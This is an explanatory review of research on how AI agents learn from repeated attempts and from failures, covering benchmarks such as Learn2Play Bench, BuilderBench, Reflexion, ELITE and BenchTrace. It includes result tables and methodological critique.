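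The results for Kimi K3 show more clearly that agents with the same mean score can differ in how much they learn. The model had a mean of 48.0 both with EvoTest and with full histories of earlier episodes, and its peak was almost the same, but its learning gain was 1.8 with EvoTest and 16.9 with full histories.

The records of play give some idea of what the better learners did. In one run of Poisoner, Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted, worked out that sourness didn't matter, and then tested saltiness. In another run, GPT-5 Mini chose the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in three of the five episodes, although the king had already refused dishes in that position.

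Agents sometimes failed even when they knew the rules. In Haunted Inn, where certain guests must not have certain rooms or neighbours, Opus 5 wrote down the relevant rules correctly but then gave each guest the first acceptable room, which left no safe room for the last guest. In the next episode, it planned ahead and kept some rooms free.

### What the agent carries over

Li and colleagues also compared five ways of carrying experience between episodes against a control that retains nothing, using three models in a simpler harness. The last two columns of the table are averages over the three models.

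| What the agent keeps | Gain, Kimi K3 | Gain, Opus 5 | Gain, GPT-5 Mini | Average peak | Average mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.3 | −5.1 | −0.1 | 52.3 | 33.0 |
| Full histories | +16.9 | +11.4 | +5.9 | 57.6 | 44.5 |
| Reflections (Reflexion) | +14.8 | +11.6 | +3.6 | 60.0 | 41.2 |
| Lessons (ReasoningBank) | +8.3 | +12.3 | −0.4 | 57.3 | 39.3 |
| Revised prompt and code (EvoTest) | +1.8 | +9.4 | +7.4 | 58.7 | 43.7 |
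| Routines from successes (Agent Workflow Memory) | +4.8 | +0.7 | −2.9 | 51.3 | 34.6 |

An agent that keeps nothing from one episode to the next can't learn across episodes, so its true gain should be about zero. The measured gains of +0.3 and −5.1 therefore roughly show how far a gain can drift from zero without any learning. Some of the −5.1 may also be because later instances of the reshuffled games were harder.

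As with repair gain, subtracting the result without stored experience gives a fairer measure of how much full histories help. By this measure, they help Kimi K3 and Opus 5 almost equally, by 16.6 and 16.5 points. Without the subtraction, the figures are 16.9 and 11.4, which makes full histories seem more helpful to Kimi K3.

The control's average peak was 52.3, and its average score was 33.0. A peak is the best of five or ten attempts, so it will be well above the average even if the agent learns nothing.

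Li and colleagues conclude that raw histories can work better than more elaborate methods, because a summary may turn weak evidence into a firm rule. In one run of GemForge, Opus 5 with EvoTest tried one combination of higher-grade gems, which failed. Its revised prompt then ruled out all such combinations, including some that would have worked.

Full histories had the best average gain, but their lead over reflections is small enough to be due to chance. In the game GemForge, Kimi K3 averaged a peak of only 28.6 with full histories, compared with 81.8 with EvoTest. The clearer finding is that Agent Workflow Memory, which ignores failed episodes, was little better than keeping nothing from earlier attempts.

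EvoTest and full histories also scored much closer together here than on J-TTL, where EvoTest scored 0.47 and full histories 0.13. This may be because newer models make better use of long transcripts. EvoTest may also have benefited on J-TTL from o3's knowledge of published games, which would not help with invented ones.

### The same model in another harness

Two of the models also played in the coding harness made by their own developer. The table compares these results with the OpenCode scores.

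| Model and harness | Peak | Mean | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 | +5.13 |
| Opus 5, Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 | +6.59 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL, OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 | +3.71 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL, Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | +22.2 | +5.66 |

Running GPT-5.6-SOL in Codex instead of OpenCode raised its peak by 17 points, which took it from eighth place among the models in OpenCode to about level with Opus 5. Opus 5 in Claude Code beat every other agent in the study, including the newer Opus 5.5 in OpenCode, on all four measures. Li and colleagues suggest that models do better in the harnesses they were trained with, but didn't test this.

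OpenCode beat the six simpler harnesses when the model was Kimi K3 or Opus 5. One likely reason is that OpenCode let the model choose when to reread old feedback or write a program to check an idea. GPT-5 Mini didn't benefit from this freedom. It peaked at 34.0 in OpenCode and 48.7 in the simpler harness with no memory.

### When the game changes

An agent can improve at a fixed game by memorising a good sequence of actions. To measure how much learning survives a change of details, Li and colleagues made a second version of each of the ten reshuffled games, in which the same instance returned every time. Both versions had the same hidden rules, and each run lasted ten episodes. The table gives the learning slopes and the share of its slope that each agent kept after reshuffling.

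| Agent | Same instance | Reshuffled | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 | 113% |
| GPT-5.6-SOL in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 | 108% |
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 | 86% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 3.72 | 1.78 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 | 46% |

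All nine agents still improved when the details changed, so they must have learned more than a list of actions. They are unlikely to have improved just because later episodes were easier, since Opus 5 with no memory had a slope of −0.41 on the reshuffled games.

Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the same instance was repeated, but the slope of its learning curve fell by more than half after reshuffling, while Opus 5 kept 86% of its slope. In one episode of the office game, for example, Opus 5 had learned which objects on a boss's desk went with which preferences, so it could usually pick the right action for a new boss immediately, and it reached the maximum score of 137. Sonnet 5 tested each boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67.

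Li and colleagues report that weaker models tend to lose more. This pattern doesn't always hold, since Gemini 3.5 Flash outscored Kimi K3 in the main comparison but lost twice as much here. Drops of less than a point may well be due to chance. A low slope on the repeated instance can also mean that an agent found a good strategy early and had little left to gain, which may be why GPT-5.6-SOL seems to lose nothing in Codex.

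These games test whether the player can apply a rule to a new case, but most don't test compositional generalisation. Butterfly comes closest, as the player works out how traits are inherited and then breeds new combinations of them.

### The best person and the average agent

College students played the same games through the same interface, with 21 to 30 people per game. Li and colleagues paid them to take part, with bonuses for the highest scores. For each game, the researchers selected the player with the highest peak score, then averaged these players' results over the 20 games.

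| Players | Peak | Mean | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 | +7.33 |
| Best three | 79.1 | 50.1 | +18.9 | +5.54 |
| Best five | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 | +4.62 |
| Everyone | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 | +2.72 |
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 | +6.59 |

The study's main finding, that top human players reach higher peaks than any agent, rests on an unfair comparison. The human figure combines the best result among 21 to 30 people in each of 20 games, so it may not describe any one person. The agent's figure is an average over three runs. Even with this advantage, humans lead by only 2.5 points, which is within the agent's margin of error.

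Using a model's best run instead of its average can change whether it outscores the best person. In Catnip, one of the hardest games, the best person reached 70.3, while GPT-6 Astra's peak scores across three runs averaged 62.7 with a standard deviation of 33.4. For three scores to have that average and standard deviation, the highest must be at least 82, so the model's best run beat the best person.

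On average, though, people peaked at 43.6, lower than every agent except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode. This comparison may be unfair to people. Some seem to have stopped trying, and in Model Auditor, where players probe a machine to work out its rules, the two best players made almost no tests in the later episodes. People also couldn't use code, while agents in the coding harnesses could write programs to search for the answer. A better test would use some games to choose the strongest people, then compare them with agents on different games.

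Li and colleagues also suggest that people explore more than agents. In the fixed games, the similarity between actions in consecutive episodes, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best in the next episode in 13 of 39 cases (33%), and agents in 52 of 238 (22%).

This is weak evidence. The people were chosen for having the three highest peaks in each game, so we would expect them to set more personal bests. The agents were Opus 5 with each of the six memory settings, including no memory, and an agent without memory can't deliberately try something different from last time. The gap between 33% and 22% could also be chance.

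### Building with blocks

*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer et al., 2025) is the main embodied test of repeated attempts. In this benchmark, a simulated robot arm has to build a given structure from cubes. The agent receives the position of every cube as text and can give commands such as "pick and place" or specify smaller movements.

In the 2026 version, Ghugare and colleagues tested GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 23 easy and 27 hard tasks. They ran the agents in two set-ups, one with a single episode and one with three episodes in which the agent carried written reflections from each to the next. With reflections, the agents succeeded on over 90% of the easy tasks, most of which need only ordinary picking and placing. The agents almost always failed on the hard tasks, and the best one, Gemini 3 Flash with reflections, solved two of them.

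One hard task is to build a T shape, with two cubes side by side on top of a third. Each cube is 4 cm wide, so the centre of each upper cube lies 2 cm from the middle, directly above the edge of the base, and a slight nudge tips it off. Turning the base by 45 degrees solves this because its corners then reach 2.8 cm from the middle, so the centre of each upper cube sits safely over the base.

Opus 4.6 never found this. In the first episode, it placed the same cube in the same way three times, and the cube fell each time. In its notes, it correctly identified the problem as instability but proposed that the two upper cubes would steady each other. By the third episode, it had concluded that it could get at most two of the three cubes into place. It mentioned setting a cube at an angle, but only as something unlikely to work.

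*AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, a 2026 post by Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach on the same experiments, describes similar failures in three other tasks. In one, two cubes have to end up in mid-air, one above the other. The agent suggested in its notes that an invisible base might support them, though cubes had already fallen to the ground in that spot. The solution is to stack the cubes, grip them together and hold them up. In another task, the agent blamed its trouble on the angle of the gripper without checking whether that was true.

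In these cases the agent remembered its failures, but it recorded the wrong explanation and then relied on it. Ghugare and colleagues think the main problem is a lack of exploration, since the agents always took the action that seemed most likely to finish the task and never tried something just to see what would happen.

The agents may instead have lacked the idea of turning the base. Someone who knows the geometry can solve the T shape on paper. For an earlier version of the benchmark, Princeton University's *BuilderBench* project page reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to write a correct plan for any of five hard tasks, including this one. Those models had no chance to experiment, so poor experimenting can't explain their failures. Researchers could test this explanation by telling the agent to turn the base and checking whether it then builds the T.

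The results are also a poor measure of learning. Ghugare and colleagues ran each test once and didn't include an agent that made three attempts without notes, so we can't tell how much of any improvement came from learning rather than luck. Three episodes is also a short series, and all three models are older than the strongest ones in Learn2Play Bench.

### Errors of exploration and exploitation

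An agent may keep failing because it hasn't looked for new information (an exploration failure) or because it hasn't used the information it already has (an exploitation failure). In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed a grid world that separates the two.

The agent moves one cell at a time and learns what a cell contains only by visiting it. Some cells hold tasks with meaningless names, and some tasks can be done only after others. The agent may find task B, learn that B requires A, search for A and then have to walk back to B. A task is ready when the agent knows where the task is and has completed all its prerequisites.

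| Situation | What the agent should do | A wrong step counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No task is ready | Explore | Exploration error |
| The final goal is ready | Go to the goal | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are ready, and no cells are left to explore | Go to one of them | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are ready, and some cells are unexplored | Either | Both |

A step is wrong if it brings the agent no closer to any sensible destination. This rule alone would miss an agent that paces back and forth between two destinations, since every step brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore also keep a score for going over old ground since the last progress:

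S = loops closed + extra crossings + extra visits

The third and later crossings between the same two cells count as extra, as do the third and later visits to the same cell. For example, if an agent steps from one cell to the next, back, and then forward again, the last step is its third crossing and counts as extra. When there are several possible destinations, a step that raises S is an error.

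Across 13 models, the rate of exploration errors, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, while the rate of exploitation errors accounted for 0.6%. The task's design explains part of this difference. An agent that explores badly can't finish, and it may make few exploitation errors because it has found little to exploit.

When the harness kept a record of the map and the tasks, success rose from 63.0% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 51.9% to 88.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Flash Lite's exploration error rate fell from 0.172 to 0.030, so much of what looked like poor exploration was poor memory of where the agent had already been. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration raised its success from 63% to 80%, while a sentence favouring exploitation lowered it to 50%.

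When the tasks were given familiar names, as steps in cooking pasta, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%. Flash Lite's stayed at 25%, and its exploration errors became more common.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time in the main test, so the test cannot show whether newer models do better. It also measures behaviour within one episode, with no second attempt. Opus 4.6 passed this test but failed to build the T, which suggests that searching a map thoroughly and thinking of a new way to use a block are different abilities.

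*Look Before You Leap* (2026) tests whether exploration in one episode helps with tasks in a later one. In three text environments, including ALFWorld, agents first explored without a task. A fixed model, Qwen3-4B, then attempted tasks using what they had found. Poor exploration sometimes made that model do worse. Reinforcement learning on tasks can also reduce exploration. Qwen3-4B covered 28.5% of the checkpoints when exploring before this training and 18.8% after it.

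Models also often settle too early outside embodied tasks. On the search problems in *Failing to Explore* (2026), models did worse than simple programs that first sample widely and then concentrate on the best area. One small model found a local maximum and spent most of its remaining tries near it.

But more exploration is not always better, because when results are noisy, an agent also has to repeat some tests to find out whether a good result was luck. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a fixed budget of simulated laboratory tests. Three models repeated tests too often, using most of the budget on repeats, while another trusted single readings too much in one setting. The models that repeated too much did so less when given a list of untried candidates, and two of them then made much better choices on real protein data. Such a list is easy to write when the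 candidates are known in advance, but for the T shape, somebody would first have to think of turning the base.

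## Experiments on learning from failure alone

In the tests of repeated attempts, most agents could learn from both successful and failed episodes. An agent facing an unfamiliar and difficult task may have only failed ones. Researchers have therefore tested what agents learn from failed episodes, and whether the lessons help with new tasks or only with retrying the same one.

### Reflexion and the value of a retry

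*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) used 134 ALFWorld tasks to test written reflections, with GPT-3 choosing the actions. After each failed attempt, the task returned to its starting state, and the model tried again with its last three reflections in the prompt.

ALFWorld reports only whether a task is complete, so the agent needed another way to tell that an unfinished attempt was going badly. Shinn and colleagues tried having a language model judge the attempt and, separately, using a simple rule that ended the attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions.

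With the simple rule, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. A comparison agent that restarted under the same rule but wrote no notes stopped improving after six or seven rounds and finished about 22 percentage points lower. Both agents could retry, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gap.

However, the agent used each note only on the task that had produced it. Shinn and colleagues describe two ways the notes helped. Sometimes the agent identified an early mistake, such as acting as if it held an object it had never picked up. At other times it had too many cupboards to search in one attempt, and its notes let it search the room more thoroughly over several. The first kind of note might help in another kitchen, but a record of which cupboards were empty would not. The experiment didn't test the notes on new tasks, so the 130 successes don't show how much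 of the learning was of each kind.

### A test without successes

Zhao and colleagues separated the two in October 2026, in the study that supplied the frame for repair and transfer used above. They also removed every success from what the agent could learn from. The experiment has four steps:

1. For each model, the researchers look for tasks that it fails in three separate tries with no stored experience. For ALFWorld, they search a pool of 3,693 tasks and aim for 200 such failures.
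2. The agent starts with an empty store and attempts these tasks one after another.
3. A controller checks each attempt. It discards the record of a success and passes the record of a failure to the updater.
4. The controller hides its verdict, along with any scores and correct answers, from both the agent and the updater.

If y is the hidden verdict, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, the store changes as follows:

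Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ if yₜ = 1

Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, τₜ) if yₜ = 0

The updater doesn't know that it sees only failures, so it can mistake a failed episode for a successful one.

The study compares the learning methods ReasoningBank, SkillOpt and Evo-Harness. Evo-Harness builds guidance into the harness, including general strategies for all tasks and separate procedures for recurring task types. SkillOpt kept its validation check, so it still got some indirect help from successes.

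The ten models range from Qwen3.5-4B to GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the four environments, only ALFWorld has household tasks, which it describes in text. In the others, the agent handles customer-service requests (τ²-Bench-Verified), works on realistic websites (WebArena-Verified), or uses a simulated online shop (WebShop).

### Better retries, little transfer

On ALFWorld, the agents solved some of the tasks they had failed when they retried with the updated store. Success on the 134 held-out tasks rose little, and for some combinations of model and method it fell as the store grew. With SkillOpt, for example, Qwen3.5-27B solved more of its failed tasks on retry than Qwen3.5-4B did, yet its held-out success declined.

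Zhao and colleagues extended the ALFWorld stream to 800 tasks for three models, but the extra experience didn't solve the problem. Held-out success fell further for Qwen3.5-27B with Evo-Harness and levelled off for Qwen3.5-4B with SkillOpt, although both agents still solved some failed tasks on retry.

On the WebArena web tasks, agents using ReasoningBank succeeded on 3.5% to 15.4% of retries. On the site modelled on Reddit, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B succeeded on 11.1% of retries, but its held-out score fell from 15 tasks out of 27 to 13. Qwen3.5-4B's score fell from seven to two. A change of two tasks is too small to be informative by itself, but most combinations on these sites finished at or below their starting level.

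The WebShop results show that transfer is possible. The average score rose from 21.6 to 32.2 for Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt, which has a validation check, but fell from 31.1 to 23.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness, which does not.

The retry figures are success rates, not repair gains, so they include lucky retries. The lessons came from the tasks that were hardest for each model, but the held-out set also included ordinary tasks, so a correct lesson about a rare difficulty may seldom apply. The single pass over 134 tasks could also miss a small gain, since a score near 50% has a margin of error of eight or nine points. However, a large general benefit should have appeared across most models, and it did not.

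### Four kinds of wrong lesson

To find out why the lessons didn't transfer, Zhao and colleagues had three people trace a sample of updates from the failed episode to the stored lesson. They found four kinds of error. The first example below comes from ALFWorld, and the others from web and customer-service tasks.

- **False success:** The agent praises something that contributed to the failure. It had to look at a statue under a desk lamp, and it spent its first 20 steps on ten drawers. It then found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps looking for the lamp. In its notes, it recommended searching every container of one type before moving to the next.
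- **Misattribution:** The agent blames the wrong cause or misses the real one. It had to open a category called "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves" but settled for "Racks, Shelves & Drawers". In its notes, it recommended checking the category label on the page. It had already done that, and its real mistake was to accept a different name.
- **Distortion:** The agent makes a correct observation too general. In WebShop, a shopper must go back from the results page before starting a new search. The agent turned this into a rule to go back from every results page, which would prevent it from ever opening a product.
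- **Harmful guidance:** The agent turns a bad judgement into an instruction that causes further failures. After one failed support call, it made a rule to transfer customers to a human if three explanations hadn't worked. It followed the rule in two later calls and failed both, with available repairs still untried.

In the second of those calls, the agent caused the confusion itself by telling the customer to look for internal tool names in the phone's menus. Nobody repeated the calls without the rule, so the agent might have failed them anyway.

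The table gives the percentage of reviewed ALFWorld updates that contained each error.

| Model and method | False success | Misattribution | Distortion | Harmful guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, ReasoningBank | 41.3 | 46.5 | 32.6 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | 43.8 | 39.7 | 28.8 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Evo-Harness | 29.9 | 38.6 | 31.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 21.2 | 31.0 | 25.7 | 23.9 |

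One update can contain several errors, so the columns don't add up to the overall error rate. At least 46.5% of the ReasoningBank updates and at least 31% of the updates by GPT-5.6 Sol must have contained an error. Across all the environments in this analysis, the rates ranged from 20% to 44% for false success, 25% to 53% for misattribution, 20% to 35% for distortion and 23% to 43% for harmful guidance.

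Some of the false successes probably occurred because the updater could not see the verdicts. If it had known that the statue task failed, it would have had less reason to praise the search. The other errors could occur even with a clear verdict. In BuilderBench, for example, the agent saw its blocks fall and still recorded the wrong explanation.

### When the lessons are correct

Zhao and colleagues tested whether wrong lessons were the whole problem by keeping only the lessons that people had checked and found correct. If so, the remaining experience should be useful on new tasks. They compared this reduced store with the full store and with no experience on the same tasks. The test covered five settings: Qwen3.5-27B with ReasoningBank on ALFWorld and τ²-Bench, and GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness on those two and WebShop.

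Keeping only correct lessons modestly improved performance on retries in all five settings. In four of them, however, final held-out success was no higher than with no experience. The researchers found that the correct lessons still applied mainly to the steps and conditions of the original task.

Even a general lesson, such as to open a microwave before using it, adds nothing if the model already does this without being told. The check removed errors, but it didn't select lessons for their value on other tasks.

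Lessons can also be screened by whether they are likely to improve performance. *EvoGuard* (2026) trains a selector to decide which rewrites of a skill document an agent should accept. With Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B acting in ALFWorld, success averaged 36.7% without skills, about 45.5% when the agent accepted every rewrite and 56.5% when the selector screened them. Using a language model that hadn't been trained for selection gave results no better than accepting every rewrite. Even unscreened rewrites helped here, so held-out scores on ALFWorld don't have to stay flat as they did in the failure-only study.

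### Whether successes teach more

Zhao and colleagues next relaxed their rules one at a time, using Qwen3.5-27B. One version of the agent learned only from successes, and another learned from a mixture of successes and failures. A third still learned only from failures but received the official verdicts. In ALFWorld, the verdicts list which conditions of the goal the agent met, and in τ²-Bench they also include the actions it should have taken. After a failure, a fourth version could return to the environment for ten more turns to investigate.

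Learning from successes raised held-out performance most. The mixture also helped, though generally less. Verdicts and extra interaction improved only modestly on the original failure-only results. Allowing 20 turns of investigation instead of five or ten usually added only a small further gain.

The researchers conclude that successes provide a complete sequence of actions that works, which failures lack. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the agents learned from different tasks. The success stream contained tasks that the model had solved in all three preliminary tries, while the failure stream contained tasks that it had failed three times. The agent that learned from successes therefore also had easier tasks.

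Easier tasks could help because their records are probably shorter and simpler to interpret, and their lessons may suit the held-out tasks better. Hiding the verdicts also favours the success stream, because an updater that assumes every episode went well will be wrong about every episode in the failure stream but none in the success stream.

The model could already solve the tasks in the success stream without notes, so its gain may have come from solving familiar tasks more reliably. That would be useful, but it differs from learning to solve tasks that were previously too hard.

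A fairer comparison would use tasks that the agent solves about half the time. Researchers could record one success and one failure on each task, then build separate stores from the successes and the failures. Both stores would cover the same tasks with the same number of updates, so a difference in performance on held-out tasks would be much easier to interpret.

Other studies don't find a consistent advantage for successes. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), agents learned from earlier runs in ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, and PlanCraft, which tests planning in Minecraft. The agents learned more from failed runs than from successful ones, and most from both together. But when they kept only the lessons, without the evidence behind them, failed runs also led to the most regression, at 9.3% in PlanCraft and 9.4% in ScienceWorld. In Learn2Play Bench, a method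 that saved routines only from successes did little better than saving nothing.

Whether agents learn more from failures or successes may depend on the task. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) compares lessons from each on Gaia2, a set of non-embodied software tasks. Lessons from failures raised success on search tasks by 14.3 percentage points because they ruled out approaches that didn't work. Lessons from successes were better for carrying out procedures, where they added 9.0 points. Household tasks often involve both searching and following a procedure, such as finding a potato and then heating it correctly.

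A failed episode can contain successful steps. If an agent finds, slices and heats a potato but drops it on the way to the counter, most of what it did is worth repeating. *EmbodiExp* (2026) describes a method that judges each part of an episode separately. It saves the actions that worked, along with warnings about those that didn't, and records the conditions in which each applies. This makes better use of a failure, provided the agent can tell which steps worked, and the false successes in ALFWorld show how easily it can get this wrong.

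### ELITE

Some embodied methods do report gains on new tasks. These results need some caution because researchers typically report such methods as wins on the one benchmark where they help, as Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*.

*ELITE* (Wei, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that sees camera images and has fixed weights on the household tasks in EmbodiedBench. The agent starts with an empty pool of strategies. After each episode, it finds out whether it succeeded. If it did, it records the steps that worked. If it failed, it records the likely cause and a way to avoid it. Another prompt has the model add the new lesson to the pool, revise an old one or remove an outdated one.

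Before a new task, the agent drafts a rough plan and retrieves the four strategies whose original plans were most similar to it. This lets it match tasks that share a procedure but few words. For example, when the agent had to put a clean plate on the counter, it retrieved strategies from cleaning a spatula and a washcloth. Both included putting the object in the sink before turning on the tap, a step missing from the plan the agent made without them.

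The agent attempts each task once, in random order, so it can't improve by retrying. The table gives the average percentage success on ordinary and long tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Without ELITE | With ELITE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ALFRED tasks | 52 | 61 |
| InternVL3-78B, ALFRED tasks | 37 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Habitat tasks | 59 | 63 |
| InternVL3-78B, Habitat tasks | 62 | 67 |

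The four transfer gains range from 4 to 9 points. Any one of them could be due to chance, but all are positive. They also include the early episodes, when the pool was almost empty, so an agent with a full pool might gain more.

Wei and colleagues found that success on the long ALFRED tasks rose from 49% with an empty pool to 56% after ten tasks, 60% after 30 and 66% after 50. But each test used all the long tasks, including those the agent had already attempted, so the 66% mixes retries with new tasks. The agent scored 62% when it met each long task only once, which is better evidence of transfer.

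ELITE doesn't contradict the failure-only study, because its agent also learned from successes, had access to the outcome of every episode, and practised on ordinary tasks as well as hard ones. ELITE didn't include a version that learned only from failures, so we can't tell how much the failures contributed.

In another experiment, the agent could compare its attempts with expert demonstrations from three categories of ALFRED task. On two categories without demonstrations, success rose from 42% to 68% and from 47% to 62%. These gains are much larger than those from the agent's own experience, as we would expect if good examples transfer well. However, the fixed model was learning from an expert, which an agent working alone in a new kitchen would not have.

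### Reflective Test-Time Planning

In *Learning from Trials and Errors*, Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead changed the model's weights during an episode. Their method, Reflective Test-Time Planning, uses three copies of one vision-language model. The first proposes several actions, and the second scores each from 0 to 100 on how well it would be likely to work. The agent carries out the highest-scoring action, and the third copy writes an assessment of the result.

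When the agent leaves a room or has taken five steps, the third copy also reassesses earlier actions in the light of what has happened since. For example, it may lower the score for putting a toy car in a box if the car took the only space large enough for another object. The new score, s, becomes a reward:

r = 2s / 100 − 1

Training then adjusts the first copy to reduce this loss, where p(a | x) is the probability it gives to action a in situation x:

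Loss = −r · log p(a | x)

An action that scores 80 has a reward of 0.6, so the model becomes more likely to choose it, while one that scores 20 has a reward of −0.6 and becomes less likely. The second copy also learns to predict the later assessments, and the third stays fixed.

The main test used household tasks in the BEHAVIOR-1K simulator, such as packing objects into limited space or preparing a meal in the right order. None of the tasks, scenes or object positions appeared in the model's earlier training. The agent had one attempt of up to 30 steps at each task. It succeeded on 33.7% on average, compared with 9.9% for Reflexion and 11.2% for the best of the six alternative methods. The table shows the results when Hong and colleagues removed parts of the method.

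| Version | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 33.7 |
| Acting model not updated | 22.2 |
| Scoring model not updated | 12.2 |
| No weight updates or later assessments | 12.5 |
| No scoring of several candidate actions | 11.5 |
| None of these parts | 10.4 |

The comparison is stronger evidence of learning within the episode than a recovery rate would be, because the version with no updates could still respond to problems but solved far fewer tasks. Although the full method takes about three times as long per step, the extra time doesn't explain the difference, since the simplest version made no progress when given three times as many steps.

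The size of the advantage depends heavily on how the researchers fine-tuned the model before the test. Without fine-tuning, the method solved no tasks. GPT-5 wrote the training examples with access to full descriptions of the scenes. The researchers tried 15 combinations of data and training time, and the main result comes from the best one. With three times as much data, the simplest version rose to 15.9% and the full method fell to 20.7%, which cut the advantage from 23 points to five.

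The method also worked outside this simulator. It solved eight of 41 tasks set in 3D scans of real homes, while the best alternative solved three. A real robot arm placing objects in a cupboard fitted 40.6% of them with the method and 13.1% without it. The method had no extra training on the real arm.

These experiments used new tasks and no retries, but they don't measure transfer between episodes, because the agent was scored in the same episode in which it learned. To measure transfer, researchers could keep the updated weights, start a different task with updates switched off, and compare the agent with one that has the original weights. Like ELITE, the method learned from both successful and failed actions.

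### Testing the diagnosis itself

A rising or falling success rate doesn't show whether the agent understood its mistakes. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026; a different team from EmbodiedCLBench's) tests that understanding directly, using 1,821 recorded episodes from six environments, including ALFWorld, BabyAI and the Jericho text adventures. Two AI models marked the important mistakes in each episode, and a human expert settled their disagreements.

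The test has three parts. The model first says whether the episode contains a failure worth addressing, then identifies the steps where it happened, then explains the cause. To pass the second part, its answer must overlap enough with the marked steps:

Overlap = steps in both ranges / steps in either range

The pass mark is an overlap of 0.6. If the mistake runs from step 10 to step 19 and the model answers 12 to 21, the two ranges share eight of the 12 steps they cover together, so the overlap is 0.67 and the answer passes.

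GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B both noticed about 94% of the failures, but fewer than 30% of their reflections passed all three parts. The first part, noticing the failure, is easy because the researchers chose episodes that contained mistakes, so a model that always reported a failure would score highly. Wrong explanations were the most common reason that reflections failed. Both models are older than GPT-5.6 Sol, which also gave the wrong cause for 31% of its ALFWorld failures in the failure-only study.

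A second test checks whether the agent avoids a mistake after seeing an example of it. The agent first receives a recorded episode containing the mistake, sometimes followed by unrelated episodes. It then takes over another episode just before the same kind of mistake would occur. The failure avoidance rate is the share of cases in which it avoids the mistake.

On ALFWorld, Qwen3-32B avoided the mistake in 15.4% of cases with no experience and 16.1% with Reflexion. The best method, MemRL, which learns which memories are worth retrieving, reached 28.5%. GPT-4.1 avoided the mistake in 18.5% of cases with no experience and 16.5% with Reflexion. Reflexion's notes, which helped so much with retries in 2023, did little here to prevent a known type of mistake.

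An agent can complete more tasks even as it gets worse at avoiding past mistakes. In BabyAI, a memory system called ReMem raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 4.9% to 33.5%, while its avoidance rate fell from 24.0% to 14.6%. The avoidance rate is imprecise, because the automatic method for judging whether a mistake recurred was right only 81.8% of the time.

Agents avoided more errors when they had diagnosed the original mistake correctly. Of single-step errors, they avoided 48.5% after a fully correct reflection and 37.3% otherwise. Finding the right steps without explaining the cause didn't help. Some of the 11-point difference may arise because mistakes that are easy to explain are also easy to avoid.

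Huang and colleagues also varied how closely the example matched the test. In the Jericho games, agents scored best when both came from the same episode and worst when the example came from a different game. If an example from a different game was their only experience, agents scored lower than the agent with no experience, whichever learning method they used. They still avoided some of the mistakes they had seen, but they applied lessons from one game too rigidly in another. The disadvantage shrank once they had seen a wider range of episodes.

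## Comparisons with people and animals

When an agent fails to learn a task in three attempts, three attempts may be too few. A baseline from people or animals can rule this out, because if untrained people usually learn the task in three attempts, it can be learned that quickly. A baseline also helps to judge how efficient an agent is. For example, an agent that needs 40 moves to solve a puzzle is slow if people need only 20.

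Both uses require the agent and the person or animal to face much the same task. Researchers have tried to match the tasks in studies with rodents, children and adults, and have come much closer in some than in others.

### Rodent experiments drawn as text

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) redraws nine classic rodent experiments as grids of text characters. In the Morris water maze, an animal swims around a pool until it finds a hidden platform. In the radial arm maze, it has to collect food from four of eight arms without revisiting an arm. In the shuttle box, a signal warns the animal to move to the other compartment before it gets a shock.

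The agent can move forward, turn left, turn right or stay still. For every task, it gets the same prompt, which describes a "behavioral experiment" with instructions to maximise reward. The prompt includes general advice, such as repeating whatever brings a reward, but the agent has to work out the goal for itself. It sees its last five observations and actions, and up to 500 characters of its own notes.

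The table gives average success over the nine tasks for the seven proprietary models and the best of six open-weight ones.

| Agent | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1 |
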